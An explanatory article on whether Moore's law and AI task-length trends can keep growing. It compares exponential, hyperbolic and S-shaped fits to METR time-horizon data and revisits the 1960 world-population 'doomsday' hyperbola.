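# Can Moore's law continue? Growth curves, the physical limits of computing, and singularity, plateau or collapse

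## Growth curves, physical limits and three possible futures

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described a first version of the trend in 1965. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, and the length of that interval is called its doubling time. At Moore's pace, sixty years allow thirty doublings, which multiply a quantity by about a billion and would turn a handful of components into several billion.

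People have long disagreed about how long such growth can last and what follows it. Growth might run away as computers help to design better computers ever faster, level off at a ceiling, or exhaust whatever supports it and end in collapse. No physical quantity can reasonably be expected to grow exponentially for ever. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg points out that a civilisation can reach a volume of space of at most 4πc³t³/3 in a time t, where c is the speed of light. Even with spaceflight, anything that needs matter or energy must therefore eventually grow no faster than the cube of elapsed time. Sandberg is less sure that knowledge or culture has such a limit, although any region of space can store only a finite amount of information.

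Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, made the same point to a conference of chip engineers. He had once projected the chip industry's revenue and world GDP forward, and the two lines crossed in 2017, when the industry would have been the entire economy. The talk also lists limits that Moore had expected too early. He had thought that one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) was about the narrowest line that light could print on a chip, and later that a quarter of a micron was, but by 2003 factories were working at 0.09 microns. He had also calculated that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometres (a tenth of a micron) would be too uneven to use, but they had since shrunk to a couple of nanometres. He was still sure that growth would end, though he expected it to slow gradually rather than stop suddenly.

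### One equation for four kinds of growth

Most of the curves that matter here come from a single equation:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

N is the growing quantity, dN/dt is how fast it grows, a is a positive constant, and the exponent k determines how growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by N gives the percentage growth rate, aN^k, which is usually easier to think about.

If k is zero, the growth rate is simply a, whatever the size of N. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 / a, or about 0.69/a. For every other value of k the solution is

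N(t) = [N₀^(−k) − kat]^(−1/k)

where N₀ is the starting value. With k below zero, the bracket grows steadily and N follows a power of time, which makes the growth polynomial. Setting k = −1/2 gives growth as t², and the light-speed bound corresponds to k = −1/3. Polynomial growth never stops, but in percentage terms it fades: a quantity that grows as t² is growing by 20% a year in year 10 and by 2% a year in year 100.

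With k above zero, the bracket shrinks instead and reaches zero at t = 1/(kaN₀^k), when N becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. When k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive k, however small, makes N infinite in a finite time. With k = 0.1 and a first doubling of two years, this happens after about thirty years.

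Growth can nonetheless be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date. Sandberg compares two very similar growth rates. At a rate of 1 + log N, N grows as a double exponential, which rises extremely fast but stays finite. Squaring the logarithm, to give a rate of 1 + (log N)², is enough to make N reach infinity in finite time.

A ceiling K enters the equation through one more factor:

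dN/dt = aN^(1+k) × (1 − N/K)

While N is far below K, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As N approaches K, the factor falls to zero and growth stops. With k = 0, the result is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Its relative growth rate is a(1 − N/K), so at a tenth of the ceiling the rate is still nine tenths of its original value. The curve stops accelerating at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. Hyperbolic growth under a ceiling also stays finite, but it levels off more abruptly. With k = 1, the inflection point is at two thirds of K.

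On a logarithmic plot, where each factor of ten takes up the same height, the four curves look quite different.

| Growth | Setting | Percentage growth rate | Shape on a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | k = 0, no ceiling | Constant | Straight line |
| Polynomial | k below 0, no ceiling | Falls, in the end as 1/t | Bends downward, never quite level |
| Hyperbolic | k above 0, no ceiling | Rises with N | Bends upward until vertical |
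| Logistic | k = 0, ceiling K | Falls towards zero as N nears K | Straight at first, then level |

### Why early data fit several curves

With perfect data, one could read the answer off the plot. Real data are noisy and cover only part of the curve, so small differences in k are hard to detect in a short series. Epidemiologists face this problem at the start of every outbreak. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated 500 outbreaks with an initial growth rate of 0.4 per day and k = −0.04, just below exponential. They fitted an exponential to the first fifteen days of each outbreak and used it to forecast the next fifteen. The forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within a few rounds of infection. By day 30, the formulas give about 163,000 cases for an exponential that keeps the initial rate, but about 18,000 for the curve with k = −0.04. Real outbreaks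 do not always grow near-exponentially. Chowell and Viboud cite estimates of k ranging from near zero down to about −0.6 for foot-and-mouth disease among Uruguayan farms and about −0.9 in two districts during the West African Ebola epidemic.

The ceiling of a growth curve is even harder to estimate. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about whatever will eventually slow it. They construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings coincide, so even infinitely many perfect measurements there could not tell them apart.

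In an easier test, they assumed that the curve was logistic, with a true ceiling of 1, and took five noisy readings before the inflection point. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the method assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and estimates from single runs varied far more widely than the averages.

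Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that the fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, wherever the data stop. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters said a peak was near while production kept rising. An S-curve fitted to Moore's law may be wrong in the same way. When the data stop before the inflection point, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound, at least where the constraint on growth strengthens steadily as N rises.

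Their main remedy is knowledge from outside the data, and some exists for computing. Physics limits what any machine can do, regardless of how anyone fits the curve. These limits give only an upper bound on K, because cost or electricity supply could stop growth long before physics does.

### Two meanings of singularity

A finite-time singularity is the date at which a hyperbolic formula gives infinity. It is a property of the formula, which must fail by that date. Johansen and Sornette regard such singularities as idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime, much as physicists treat the critical point of a phase transition. Some economists have ruled out any model of knowledge with k above zero, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg considers this hasty, because a model can describe the present well without holding for all time. Newton's theory of gravity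 also has singularities, but it is still useful for planets.

A technological singularity is a period in which AI improves itself so fast that progress far exceeds anything people have experienced. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958 when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

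Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Only one of them, infinite progress in finite time, requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg knows of few people, if any, who think it plausible. The common objection that nothing can become infinite does not apply to the other eight. Conversely, a data series that fits a hyperbola, such as world population for much of history, is not evidence that AI will improve itself.

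The current debate is about the finite version. In September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, they mean a sharp acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less (*Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»*, 2026). Squeezing years into months is a speed-up of about twelve times. That would be enormous for the people living through it, but progress could still plateau soon afterwards.

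Whether AI research can feed on itself in this way depends, roughly, on the sign of k. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) observes that positive feedback is not enough for an explosion, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. Intelligence must grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. The futurist and novelist Naam doubts that it does. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he reads the 2026 data as showing that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

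### Plateau and collapse

In a plateau, growth stops and the level reached then holds. That level, K, could be ten times the present one or many orders of magnitude above it (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings). Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau near today's general level of technology is unlikely. Physical law seems to allow much more, and if further progress requires many hard but separate steps, the number of steps delays it but doesn't prevent it.

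Collapse is a fall to a much lower level. Logistic growth toward a fixed limit K cannot produce it, because the curve approaches K from below and stays there. In *Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2004) name three conditions that together make a system overshoot: growth, a limit, and a delay or error in responding to that limit. If the resource base survives the overshoot, the system swings above and below its limit before settling. If the overshoot ruins the resource base, the limit itself falls and the population or economy has to shrink to fit, an outcome called overshoot and collapse.

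Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, put the idea into the logistic equation by letting the ceiling depend on past growth:

K(t) = A + B × N(t − τ)

Here A is the ceiling that nature provides, τ is a delay, and a negative B means that growth destroys part of its own support. If B = −2, N can settle at a third of A, but in the simplest version of the model that level is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 1.7 doubling times. With a longer delay, N can pass A/2 before the damage takes effect, and one delay later the ceiling is at zero. The outcomes Yukalov and colleagues list include lasting oscillations and what they call finite-time death, in which N falls to zero at a definite date. If B is 1 or more, growth keeps raising its ceiling without end. The model can therefore produce all three futures, and which one occurs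 depends largely on the sign of B, which early data are unlikely to settle.

It is unclear how well the model applies to whole societies. Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local, with other societies surviving.

### From a limit to a date

A physical limit becomes a forecast in two steps. The first is to find the headroom, the factor between present performance and the limit. The second is to count how many doublings fit into it:

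years left = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

Landauer's bound is one such limit. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, not the exponent in the growth equation. If a hypothetical chip uses a million times the minimum energy set by a limit of this kind on each operation, its efficiency can double about twenty times before it reaches the limit. At one doubling every two years, that would take about forty years.

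Because the answer depends on a logarithm, errors in the physics change it relatively little. A limit a thousand times further off would add ten doublings, or twenty years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it scales the whole answer. At three years per doubling instead of two, forty years become sixty.

*Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, extends this reasoning to everything a civilisation could ever compute. In a universe whose expansion is accelerating, a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, and they calculated that it could never process more than about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They concluded that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years. The figure matches 399 doublings of eighteen months each, starting from a single bit. A civilisation that had already processed 10³⁰ bits would have about 450 years left. These are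 upper limits, and Moore's law could end sooner.

They also assume that the doubling time stays constant, so k = 0. The earlier chip, with a headroom of a million and a first doubling of two years, reaches the limit in 40 years if k = 0, about 22 years if k = 0.1, and about 84 years if k = −0.1.

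## The length of tasks AI can do: exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped?

The measure of AI progress that people most often compare with Moore's law is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with 50% success. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, estimates it for leading models. Since 2019 its estimates have risen from about two seconds to about a working week. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of these estimates for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. Analysts have fitted exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves to much the same data, and the curves give very different forecasts.

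### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly software work and some machine-learning research. One of the easiest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up, by a factor of thirty, a program that tests trades on past data.

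METR timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. This function relates success to task length for a single model, so it is not evidence for or against horizons following an S-curve over the years.

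The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and is a poor guide to how long an AI can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being about 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

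Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. At 80% success the horizons were four to six times shorter, but they doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. The slope is more certain than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together.

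### A faster trend since 2024

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either suite. But for models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one, and for models released since 2024 it was 89 days.

Some of this speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. The top of the scale is the least certain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the others.

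Even on the old tasks, though, growth was faster after 2024 than before, rising from roughly threefold a year to tenfold, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training had become a large part.

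The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the human time rises from two minutes to 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this flat stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40. Some of the apparent acceleration in those years may be an effect of the scale, but the flat stretch cannot explain the growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

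The shape of the time-horizon curve depends partly on the units, which isn't a problem for a count of transistors. Stretching one part of the axis can make an exponential trend look faster or slower than exponential.

### A hyperbola, and the choice of error measure

A doubling time that keeps shrinking is the signature of hyperbolic growth. Kwa and colleagues had tried a hyperbola on the models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. Later that year, after the release of GPT-5, a contributor to the forum LessWrong reported the opposite result, using the curve

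H = A / (t₁ − t)^q

where H is the horizon, A sets the scale and t₁ is the date at which H becomes infinite. The exponent q is 1/k in the growth equation used earlier. With q = 2, the hyperbola had a total squared error of 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential. This seemed to make a singularity in the near future the better forecast.

A critic on the same forum then read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and measured both curves' errors on the raw horizons. When the critic fitted the exponential to the raw horizons too, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also did worse when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The original author accepted the correction and edited the post.

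The choice matters so much because least squares adds up the squares of the errors. A curve that is 20% too low everywhere is off by 0.4 seconds for GPT-2, at two seconds, and by almost 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model that METR put at 173 minutes in November 2025. After squaring, the error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about 27 million times as much as the one for GPT-2, and about a thousand times as much as the same percentage error for GPT-4. A fit to raw times is therefore mostly a fit to the last few models, while in a fit to logarithms a 20% error has the same weight in any year.

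Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional. METR (2026) estimates them at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. A measured horizon of two seconds might be one second or four, and one of three hours might be ninety minutes or six hours. A drawback of fitting logarithms is that GPT-2 counts as much as the newest model, so a recent bend in the data hardly changes the fitted line.

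The failure of one hyperbola does not rule out a gentler one. If k were 0.1, an increase in the horizon from five hours to forty would shorten the doubling time by less than a fifth, too little to detect in such noisy data. Yet growth with k = 0.1 would reach infinity in about four and a half years, starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months. A positive k is also plausible because AI can speed up AI research, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

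Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon if it succeeded at least half the time on tasks of any length that people can do. Its abilities would still be finite, and it could still fail at many tasks. A finite-time singularity in this series would mean that AI had exceeded the range of a scale based on human tasks.

### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

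In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the raw horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

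For a logistic curve, that date also gives a rough ceiling. METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling must be about twice that, or a little over three hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two components, to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. One component is the ability of the base model, which comes from more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which companies began to train for directly with o1. The two multiply:

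horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes, and each component follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth when base models began to slow, and the total should level off soon after reasoning slows too.

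Ge and colleagues prove a more general result about products of S-curves. Suppose we multiply n equally steep curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially at n times the rate of any one curve. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth rate falls by that curve's share, and after the last inflection the product is flat. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires new components to arrive about as fast as old ones level off. They read METR's straight line as a forecast that breakthroughs will keep coming, which they consider possible but not guaranteed.

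To compare the candidates, they calculated the average squared difference between each curve and METR's estimates:

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Raw horizons | 27 |
| Two components, both S-curves | Success on each task | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two components, flexible splines | Success on each task | 512 |
| Two components, both exponential | Success on each task | 2,875 |

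The horizons are in minutes, so the S-curve typically misses by about five minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But the score measures error in raw minutes, which the S-curve's fitting procedure minimised and METR's did not. This mismatch favours a plateau here, just as it favoured the hyperbola on LessWrong. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the comparison unfair. They add that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-component models have more adjustable parameters than METR's line.

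A rough reconstruction shows how little the early models mattered to the fit. A logistic curve that passes through o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 and reaches half its 200-minute ceiling on 6 June 2025 comes within about 20 minutes of the later models. Its early doubling time is about three months, so it falls very fast going back in time. It gives about 25 seconds for GPT-4, where METR had measured five minutes, and less than a thousandth of a second for GPT-2 instead of two seconds. With errors measured in minutes, these two misses together add about as much squared error as missing GPT-5 by five minutes.

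The two-component model is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues fitted it to the successes and failures on individual tasks, which gives the early AI models far more influence. It also supplies a mechanism, which predicts that task length will stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

### What the next models showed

METR had already published some data that contradicted the single S-curve, and more appeared almost immediately. In December 2025 it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, later revised to 320, though with an interval reaching down to 170. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% interval of five to 66 hours for that estimate. Even five hours is well above the fitted ceiling.

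These estimates are very rough. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few tasks left to set an upper limit on its time horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight hours or to 20.

METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 test tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result is enough to reject a ceiling of three hours, but it is too imprecise to show much about whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

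The two-component forecast was also too low. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes had kept doubling at METR's older pace, the horizon would have been about six hours in early July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. Even the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval was above that by the spring. The larger task suite explains some of the difference, but it had raised the estimates for recent models by only 7 to 55%. A further breakthrough may have added a third component, as supporters of the model could argue, but a model that can account for any amount of extra growth by adding components cannot be used to predict when growth will end.

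METR then added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about twelve times the ceiling of the S-curve that Ge and colleagues had fitted nine months earlier.

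A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* had found for the period since 2024. So by November the slowdown forecast for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared, and growth had not clearly accelerated further. Exponential growth is still the simplest description of the data, although its rate has changed once.

People who extrapolated the slower, older rate have been too cautious. Lee expected week-long horizons in 2027 if the horizon doubled every six or seven months. Kwa and colleagues, extending the trend since 2019, expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes only about two more doublings, which at the current pace would be complete by mid-2027.

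The time horizon for tasks that models must answer without writing out any reasoning has also risen faster than its trend. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 put this horizon above seven minutes by 2028 and at about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* already estimates 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, though Astra is close to the limit of that test as well.

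### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

These S-curves failed, but there may still be a higher ceiling. On its page, METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of slowing and because, before any slowing, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason is a good argument against trusting a fitted ceiling but, as the mathematics of the logistic curve shows, it isn't evidence that growth will continue.

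The curve obeys dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. Its solution can be written as

N / (1 − N/K) = Ce^(at)

where C is a constant. The right-hand side is the exponential that the curve follows at the start, when N is tiny. If E stands for that exponential, then N = E(1 − N/K), and in logarithms the curve lies below the exponential by

ln E − ln N = −ln(1 − N/K)

So the percentage shortfall is exactly the percentage of the ceiling already reached. The time left before the inflection point is ln(K/N − 1)/a, which gives the following figures:

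| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall in logarithms | Early doubling times left until the inflection | Months left, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon would be 10% below the exponential, while a single METR estimate can be wrong by a factor of two. If that factor marks a 95% interval, detecting a 10% shortfall at two standard errors would take about 45 models, all near that point on the curve, even if the errors were independent and the early exponential were known exactly. Analysts have to estimate the early growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate absorbs much of the shortfall. METR has measured a few leading models a year, and the inflection point would be less than a year away.

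The current figures therefore fit a plateau at ten working weeks about as well as one at a thousand. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a more elaborate statistical model, similarly found that four curves, one of which levels off, fitted METR's data equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is exponential, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 if it is faster than exponential. A LessWrong user argued in reply that the data from before 2023, which the main analysis left out, would favour exponential growth or something slightly faster.

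Noise also pushes fitted ceilings in a particular direction. Suppose that growth is exactly exponential, without any ceiling, and that three equally spaced readings should be 1, 4 and 16. For a logistic curve, 1/N is a constant 1/K plus a decaying exponential, so three readings are enough to determine K:

1/K = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂), where u = 1/N

With perfect readings, the numerator is zero and the ceiling is infinite, as it should be for an exponential. If the last reading is 20% too low, at 12.8, the formula gives a ceiling of 37, less than three times the latest value, and the inflection point is less than one doubling away. If the last reading is 20% too high, at 19.2, 1/K becomes negative and the fitted curve reaches infinity two doublings later. An error far smaller than METR's can therefore make the same exponential look as if it will soon level off or soon reach a singularity.

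This helps explain why published S-curves tend to have low ceilings. When noise raises the latest points, the fit has no finite ceiling, and the analyst is likely to report an exponential or a hyperbola. When noise lowers them, the fit has a ceiling close to the data, and the analyst publishes a paper reporting a plateau. The simulations by Sandberg and colleagues showed the same bias, and Ge and colleagues' curve is a fairly typical case, with its inflection five months before the last data point. Treating its ceiling as a lower bound would have avoided the mistake.

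METR's trend could hardly show a collapse, because it follows the best models to date and so does not fall. If companies could no longer afford to train or run large models, the chart would stop gaining new points.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

If the curve doesn't show when growth will end, a forecaster can study what drives the growth or fall back on a rule of thumb. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mocks forecasters who keep announcing that a trend, such as the growth of solar power, is about to level off. He gives first place among these forecasts to Ge and colleagues' S-curve. His rule for a trend that nobody understands is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that means about seven more years for AI.

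The reasoning assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend has lasted T years so far, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

T / (T + x)

Setting x equal to T gives one half, which is the rule. With T = 7, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, the 22% that Alexander gives. There is also a 10% chance that it ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 63 years. The distribution has a median of seven years and an infinite mean.

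The estimate depends heavily on the start date. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed, which may be 2024, when the growth rate rose, rather than 2019. If it is 2024, T is about three years, and the chance of a change within two years rises to 40%. The rule doesn't determine which date is right.

The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when the trend ends. In early 2025, an observer who counted from 2019 would have expected about six more years of seven-month doublings, but that trend was already ending because growth had become faster. The rule therefore gives no reason to expect a plateau rather than runaway growth. It is mainly useful for putting the burden of proof on anyone who says that the trend will stop this year without naming a cause.

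Another seven years at the current pace would also take task lengths far beyond anything METR could measure. Twenty-three doublings from 40 hours give a task that would take one person more than 100,000 years. The measure would need replacing long before then, even if AI were still improving.

Alexander accepts that knowledge of the process gives a better forecast than the rule. He compares AI with an epidemic, which can be forecast from how fast it spreads and how many people are still susceptible. A forecast for AI would similarly use facts such as the growth of data centres, the supply of training data and how fast researchers find new methods. Some of these have physical limits that can be calculated. The rate of finding new methods is the hardest to forecast, and it determines the outcome in Ge and colleagues' model.

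### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's curve measures performance on self-contained tasks whose results a program can usually score, and reinforcement learning improves this kind of work most easily. In its note on limitations, METR reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. The November update included tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

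In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. After Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, AI handled real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

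Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it. An expert who knows the code can therefore finish in a few minutes a task that the benchmark counts as an hour.

A constant gap, however large, would lower the whole line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon make up such a difference, but argues that the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

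OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the shorter tasks as taking about three hours and the longer ones about six, we can use METR's logistic function to convert these rates into approximate horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. This is slower than the benchmark's 3.6 months but faster than METR's original seven.

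At 80% success, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is almost no growth. Both figures are extrapolated a long way, from tasks of two hours or more, but the October one agrees with Naam's. The two horizons can diverge because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The agents have improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Kwa and colleagues had found no such divergence on the benchmark, where both horizons doubled at the same pace.

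Some of the slow growth may also come from how people use the agents. As models improve, researchers probably give them harder and vaguer jobs, so the success rate would rise more slowly than the models' ability. OpenAI's data cannot separate slower progress from more ambitious use because the tasks change from month to month, unlike those in METR's benchmark.

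## The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

The hyperbola failed on METR's data, but a famous earlier one did much better. In *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures. If growth had stayed on that curve, the population would have become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to UN figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

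Heinz von Foerster worked on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students. They gathered 24 population estimates from encyclopedias, almanacs and official statistics, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for figures that reach back to the time of Christ. In the growth equation used earlier, this corresponds to a k of 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

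The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points out that von Foerster's paper gives an error of five and a half years either way. The formula gives odd results far from the data. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as von Foerster and colleagues noted with some amusement. It also predicts one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before the population reaches infinity.

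### When the formula worked

According to Johansen and Sornette, world population passed three billion in 1960, four billion in 1974, five billion in 1987 and six billion in 1999. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* gives 6.1 billion for 2000. The actual figures below for 1975, 1993 and 2020 are interpolated, and the 2020 figure uses 8.06 billion for 2023.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
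|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 | About equal |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

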